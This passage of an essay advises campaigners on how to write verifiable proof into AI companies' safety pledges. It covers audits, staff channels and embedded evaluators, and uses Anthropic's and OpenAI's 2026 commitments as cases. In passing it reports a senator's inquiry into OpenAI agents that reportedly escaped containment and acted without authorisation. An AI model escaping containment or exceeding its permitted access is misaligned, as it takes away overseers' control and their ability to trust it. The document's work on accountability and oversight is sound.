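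Small developers could also share the cost. Koivula and Tlaie recall that after a boiler exploded in a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers, the beginning of the TÜV inspection bodies. If 20 small AI developers each paid $115,000 a year into a similar association, the $2.3 million would fund about five full-time evaluators at AVERI's rate. The association could assign the evaluators, so that no developer chose its own.

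## Writing the proof into a demand

Campaigners who win a pledge first and ask for proof later have to negotiate twice, and by the second time they have little left to offer. It is easier to put the proof into the original demand, in five steps:

1. Fix the text of the pledge, with its date and version.
2. Split the text into claims that someone can check one at a time.
3. Choose the cheapest proof that would expose a breach of each claim.
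4. State what the proof covers, what the checker may see, what the public will read and when.
5. Say in advance what counts as failure, including failure to deliver the proof.

### Fixing and splitting the text

In September 2023 Anthropic committed to define ASL-4, the fourth of its AI Safety Levels, by the time it had a model at ASL-3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the policy then in force no longer contained that commitment. A spokesperson called the 2023 version "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 revision. Anthropic later added that its policy did define the capabilities that would trigger ASL-4, but it had dropped the detailed warning-sign tests it promised in 2023. It had discussed the change in a marked-up PDF but did not flag it in its main list of revisions.

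To avoid such disputes, a demand should quote the sentence it relies on, attach a saved copy of the page, and ask the company to announce any change to that sentence 30 days before it takes effect.

Splitting up the text of a pledge that looks precise often shows that it is vague. In July 2023 OpenAI promised that, over four years, it would give 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" to a new team working on the control of AI systems much smarter than people. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, later said OpenAI had not kept the commitment. In 2024 Altman reaffirmed a pledge to spend at least 20% of the company's computing resources on safety, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*.

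These are different promises. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023 and used 300 units in 2024 alone. The 2023 wording would give the team 20 units over four years, or about five a year, while the 2024 wording would give safety work 60 units in one year. To check either promise, an auditor would need to know the total computing power, the period and which projects count as safety. A company that counted its ordinary spam filters could reach 20% without doing any more safety research.

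### Matching claims with proof

The right proof depends on who would know if the company broke its pledge and what record would show it. If the record is public, a link to it is enough. If only a few engineers know and nobody wrote anything down, an auditor with full access to the files could still miss the breach.

| | The company published something | It followed a procedure | A condition holds | Something never happened |
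|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attestation | Enough, because anyone can look for the document | Useful if it names the tester and the date, because the tester can contradict it | Weak, because outsiders can't see the settings | Very weak, because the company may not have noticed |
| Officer's certificate | Seldom needed, because a link is better evidence | Useful, because the signer has a reason to read the records first | Useful if the officer signs for a whole period, because one date proves little | Weak, because an honest signer knows only what the monitoring caught |
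| Audit | Wasteful, unless the company redacted the document | Strong, because contracts and test logs survive | Strong for the period the auditor samples, because systems record changes | Fair, because the auditor can measure how much the monitoring misses |
| Filing | Useful for redacted passages, because the regulator can read them | Useful where an official can demand the logs | Fair, because a false filing carries a penalty but soon goes out of date | Useful where the law requires incident reports, because hiding one is then an offence |
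| Protected channel | Useful if a manager changed the text, because staff saw the drafts | Strong for skipped or rushed tests, because colleagues notice them | Fair, because staff may notice that too many people have access | Useful for incidents the company hid, but useless for those nobody noticed |

Audits make up most of the cost of proof, so a demand should include them only for procedures and changing conditions, where good evidence exists but only inside the company. No kind of proof is strong for a claim that something never happened (the last column). The best request for such a claim is usually the company's incident log and a test in which an outsider plants harmless incidents and counts how many the company finds.

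### Asking a question that has an answer

A survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, is a good model for claims about procedure. It asked companies whether they had commissioned outside tests of a particular model before release, and those that said yes had to list the organisations and the risks each one covered. OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs and the American and British government institutes, and said outside testers had received early versions of its o3 model as well as the final candidates. Any of the five could have contradicted this account, which would not be true if OpenAI had said only that it works with outside experts.

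US Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) sent OpenAI numbered questions on 9 September and asked for answers by 24 September. He asked whether OpenAI had kept any information from METR and Redwood Research during their investigation of the Hugging Face attack. This is a good question because it has a yes-or-no answer that the investigators can dispute. He also asked for a list of every incident in which OpenAI's agents "escaped containment and engaged in unauthorized activities". That is harder to check, because OpenAI could decide what counts as containment. A more precise request would cover every session in which a model reached a computer that was not on the written list for that test.

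For a pledge that outsiders will test every new model, a campaign could settle the remaining details like this:

- **Scope:** every model that the company releases or lets more than 100 employees use.
- **Access:** the tester receives the final version, or a written list of the differences.
- **Publication:** the tester's name, the dates, the hours worked and a summary in the tester's own words.
- **Date:** the day of release, or the day the 101st employee gets access.

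The demand should also distinguish a broken pledge from an unproven one. If the tester's report shows that the company released the model before testing it, the company broke the pledge. If no report appears within 14 days, the pledge is unproven, and the campaign will say so publicly until the report arrives. Without the second rule, a company can postpone its proof for years and never give critics anything to refute.

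### Altman's pledge of 12 September

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei wrote on X that Anthropic would give outside evaluators "permanent, employee-level access to our systems". Sam Altman replied the same day: "Committing to having independent evaluators with employee-like access is a great idea ..." *Sam Altman, Elon Musk support Anthropic CEO’s call to pace AI development* (2026) reproduces the posts.

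It is unclear how much "the same" covers. Amodei's post gave the evaluators three jobs: checking that Anthropic follows its safety measures, reporting on incidents and assessing models' alignment during training. Altman mentioned none of these jobs and left out "permanent". The text he endorsed also came in two versions, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) promised "ongoing, employee-like access". Amodei was clearer about the purpose, writing that embedded evaluators can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to follow (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*).

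Altman also didn't say which employee he had in mind, and a security engineer can open very different files from a recruiter at the same company. He said there would be more news soon, but he didn't say who would choose the evaluators, what they could publish or when they would start.

The four agreements that OpenAI announced on 16 November were all narrower than the September exchange had suggested.

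| | Altman's wording | November agreements | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | "Independent evaluators" | Four outside groups, although OpenAI chose them and in many cases approves individual team members | Probably |
| Access | "Employee-like" | Some of the resources OpenAI's researchers use, but no internal Slack and only approved contacts | No |
| Duration | Not stated; "permanent" in Amodei's post | Six weeks for Transluce and four months for Apollo | Only if "the same" excludes permanence |
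| Purpose | Not stated; three jobs in Amodei's post | Mainly alignment and monitoring | In part |
| Deadline | Not stated | First agreements after 65 days | There was none to miss |

Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but wrote that the access was nothing like an employee's. He pointed out that none of the four groups will check whether OpenAI follows its safety practices and commitments, which he regards as an embedded evaluator's main job. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale told NPR that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees.

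Two of the safety researchers OpenAI had dismissed in October agreed. Tomek Korbak called Altman's post an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. Mikita Balesni says that in his last week there he saw outside auditors bargaining for small improvements in access, and that when he asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public commitment, nobody had a good answer. Both men have a grievance against the company, but the published terms support their main point.

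OpenAI described the agreements as a first phase. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, wrote that evaluators were getting "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models". A spokesperson told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that OpenAI expected to deepen the relationships over time. According to ITPro, the company also argued that access should depend on the task, since only some investigations need long on-site work with sensitive systems. Setting access by task is sensible security practice, and it applies to ordinary staff too. But Altman had promised access like an employee's, and OpenAI's employees can talk to one another without prior approval.

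Koch and his co-authors note that OpenAI linked the agreements to a different promise, the White House accord, which its president, Greg Brockman, had signed. The accord sets no level of access, so OpenAI can plausibly say that the agreements help it comply. Mowshowitz accepts this but objects that the company didn't mention Altman's pledge.

The critics are right that OpenAI had not kept the pledge by November, on the ordinary meaning of "employee-like". They can't show that it has broken the pledge permanently, because Altman gave no date and OpenAI says more access will follow. OpenAI could stay in the first phase for years and keep giving the same reply.

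### A clause that would have settled the dispute

A campaign could have asked Altman in September to sign the following text:

> 1. By 1 December 2026 OpenAI will have a team of outside evaluators working inside the company, and will keep one there without a break until at least 1 December 2028.
> 2. The team will have the same access to systems, records and internal messages as the employees who assess the risks of OpenAI's own models. The only exceptions are customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture.
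> 3. Any employee may speak to the team in private without asking or telling a manager.
> 4. The team will check whether OpenAI follows its Preparedness Framework, starting with the version in force on 12 September 2026. It will also report on incidents and assess models during training.
> 5. The team decides what to publish. OpenAI may remove only information in categories it has published in advance, and the team may say whether it agrees with each cut.
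> 6. Every three months the team will publish a list of the access it requested, received and was denied.
> 7. OpenAI has broken this pledge if it misses the date in clause 1 or denies access guaranteed by clauses 2 and 3. If a list under clause 6 is more than 14 days late, the pledge is unproven until the list appears.

Clause 2 specifies which kind of employee the evaluators' access should match. Its standard and three exceptions follow Anthropic's October terms with METR, as Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes them. OpenAI could still argue that its systems are harder to open safely, but it would have to explain why a rival's arrangement wouldn't work for it. Campaigners can often avoid an argument by borrowing wording a competitor has already accepted.

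The proof in clause 6 takes little work to produce, since the evaluators can compile the list from their own emails. The company can't easily influence the list because the evaluators write it. An evaluator who wants the contract renewed might leave out a refusal, which is another reason for the two-year minimum in clause 1.

If OpenAI had signed, anyone could have compared the November agreements with the text and found that the agreements fell short on internal messages, private conversations, compliance checks and duration. If it had declined, the public would have learned in September that OpenAI meant less than the access Amodei had described.

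In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) lists embedded evaluators among five elements he wants in American AI legislation, and says he hopes to formalise Anthropic's voluntary steps. A campaign could ask both companies to support writing the same clause into law, so that neither could shorten it on its own.

### When a second proof adds nothing

The clause relies on evaluators and on staff who talk to them. A second kind of proof is useful only if it can catch breaches that the first would miss.

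In the earlier example, 60 of 100 companies kept their pledge and 40 broke it. Auditors give a clean report to 54 of the 60 and, by mistake, to eight of the 40, so a reader who sees a clean report should be 87% confident that the company kept its pledge. Suppose staff also have a protected channel whose reports become public. They report about half of the broken pledges and wrongly accuse 2% of the companies that kept theirs, so about 53 of the 54 honest companies with a clean audit also have no staff reports against them.

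The result depends on the eight companies that fooled the auditors:

| Staff at the eight companies | Broken pledges that pass both checks | Confidence after a clean audit and silence |
|---|---|---|
| Speak up half the time, as elsewhere | 4 | 93% |
| Never speak up | 8 | 87% |
| Always speak up | 0 | Nearly 100% |

The first row assumes that the two checks fail independently. In the second row, the auditors miss only breaches that staff also leave unreported, so a silent hotline adds no evidence to the audit. This could easily happen if a company confines a dangerous project to five loyal people who keep few records, since the auditors would find no logs and the hotline would receive no calls. It could also happen if the auditors rely mostly on interviews, because employees who are afraid to use the hotline will probably be just as guarded with an auditor.

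A campaign can't realistically expect to reach the third row, but it can move towards it by choosing proofs with different weaknesses. Auditors should concentrate on records that staff seldom see, such as access logs, and staff should be encouraged to use the channel to report what leaves no record, such as pressure to hurry a test.

Staff can also report directly to the auditors. If they report four of the eight breaches the auditors would have missed, only four companies that broke their pledge get a clean report, and the audit alone raises a reader's confidence to 93%. Public silence from staff then adds little, because the auditors have already used what the staff know. The arrangement is still good, since an employee may prefer telling one auditor to speaking publicly. But the reader should count the audit and the silence as one strong proof, even if the company presents them as two.

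### What chicken campaigners learned

Animal-welfare groups have been writing requirements for proof into corporate pledges for longer than AI campaigners have. Under the Better Chicken Commitment, food companies promise to buy chicken raised to higher standards. The European version limits crowding to 30 kilograms of chicken per square metre and requires at least 50 lux of light and two metres of perch for every 1,000 birds. Companies must use slower-growing breeds and show that they are complying through third-party audits and annual public progress reports.

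An auditor can check most of this with a tape measure, a light meter and a delivery note. But the commitment doesn't specify who chooses the auditor or whether the public may read the findings. The annual reports have been at least as useful to campaigners as the audits. KFC signed in 2019 for Britain and several other European countries, with a deadline of 2026. In 2024 it conceded that it would miss the deadline in Britain, and blamed a shortage of slower-growing birds. The proof clause didn't make KFC keep the pledge, but it made it hard for the company to miss the deadline without saying so.

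Pledges to stop buying eggs from caged hens have a better record. The Open Wing Alliance, a coalition of animal-welfare groups, tracks them on a public website. In its recent annual reports, it counted as fulfilled roughly nine in ten of the pledges that had come due. The count relies largely on what companies publish or tell campaigners, so it is mostly self-attestation. It deserves more trust than a typical AI company's statement because egg buyers' invoices or suppliers could expose a false claim, but nobody has audited the whole list.

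National statistics offer a rough independent check. In early 2024 about 40% of American laying hens lived outside cages, according to the US Department of Agriculture. United Egg Producers, the farmers' association, estimated that about two thirds would have to by 2026 for buyers to meet all their pledges. This doesn't conflict with the alliance's figures, which count pledges worldwide that had already fallen due, because many large American pledges ran to 2025 or 2026. The 2024 share therefore shows that much remained to be done, but not that any buyer had broken a pledge. A share still near 40% after the last deadlines would show that some buyers had broken theirs, though not which ones.

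AI campaigners could use the same method. Suppose ten companies each claim that outsiders thoroughly tested eight of its models last year, and a thorough test takes one expert four months. The 80 tests would take 320 months of work. If only 20 people in the world are qualified, they could have done at most 240 months of work that year, enough for 60 tests, so at least 20 of the claimed tests either didn't happen or were less thorough than advertised.

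### When the company refuses

A company that refuses full proof may accept it in stages. It could publish a statement that cites the dated text of its pledge within 30 days, have a named officer sign it within 90 days, let an auditor check one claim within six months and extend the audit to the other claims within a year. Anthropic also gives evaluators access in stages, through three tiers, but according to Reuters, Anthropic decides when an evaluator moves up. In a demand, each stage should begin automatically on its date unless the company publishes a reason for stopping. Otherwise the company could get credit for the whole plan after completing only the first stage.

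Another option is to demand a narrower pledge that is easier to verify. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them from a distance. The treaty left out underground tests, which were harder to detect, after the American and Soviet governments failed to agree on how many inspections to allow on each other's territory. The ban reduced radioactive fallout, but both countries then carried out hundreds of underground tests.

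An AI company that refuses an audit of its pledge that its agents never enter outside systems without permission might accept an audit of a smaller claim, such as that it connected none of its hacking tests to the open internet between January and March. An auditor can check that in the network settings. As with the nuclear tests, the risk may move elsewhere, for example into training runs that the smaller claim doesn't cover. The demand should list what the smaller claim leaves out, and the campaign should keep describing the original pledge as unproven.

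If the company refuses that too, the campaign can ask for the refusal in writing and publish it. A refusal is stronger evidence of a broken pledge when agreeing would have been easy. Suppose again that 60 of 100 companies kept their pledge. If a campaign asks for an expensive audit, perhaps half of those 60 refuse, along with 70% of the 40 that broke it. A refusal then lowers a reader's confidence that the company kept its pledge only from 60% to 52%. If the campaign asks for something that takes an afternoon, such as the name of the outside tester and the date of the test, perhaps 10% of the companies that kept their pledge refuse, along with 60% of those that broke it. A refusal then lowers confidence to 20%.

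Campaigners should therefore let companies answer each item separately. A company that rejects a package of seven clauses can always say it objected to the most burdensome one. If a company instead accepts six and refuses to let staff speak privately to evaluators, everyone knows to ask about that refusal next.

The company should also give a reason for not meeting the demand, because that reason may later stop applying. If it says that no qualified evaluator is available before March, the campaign can repeat the demand in April.
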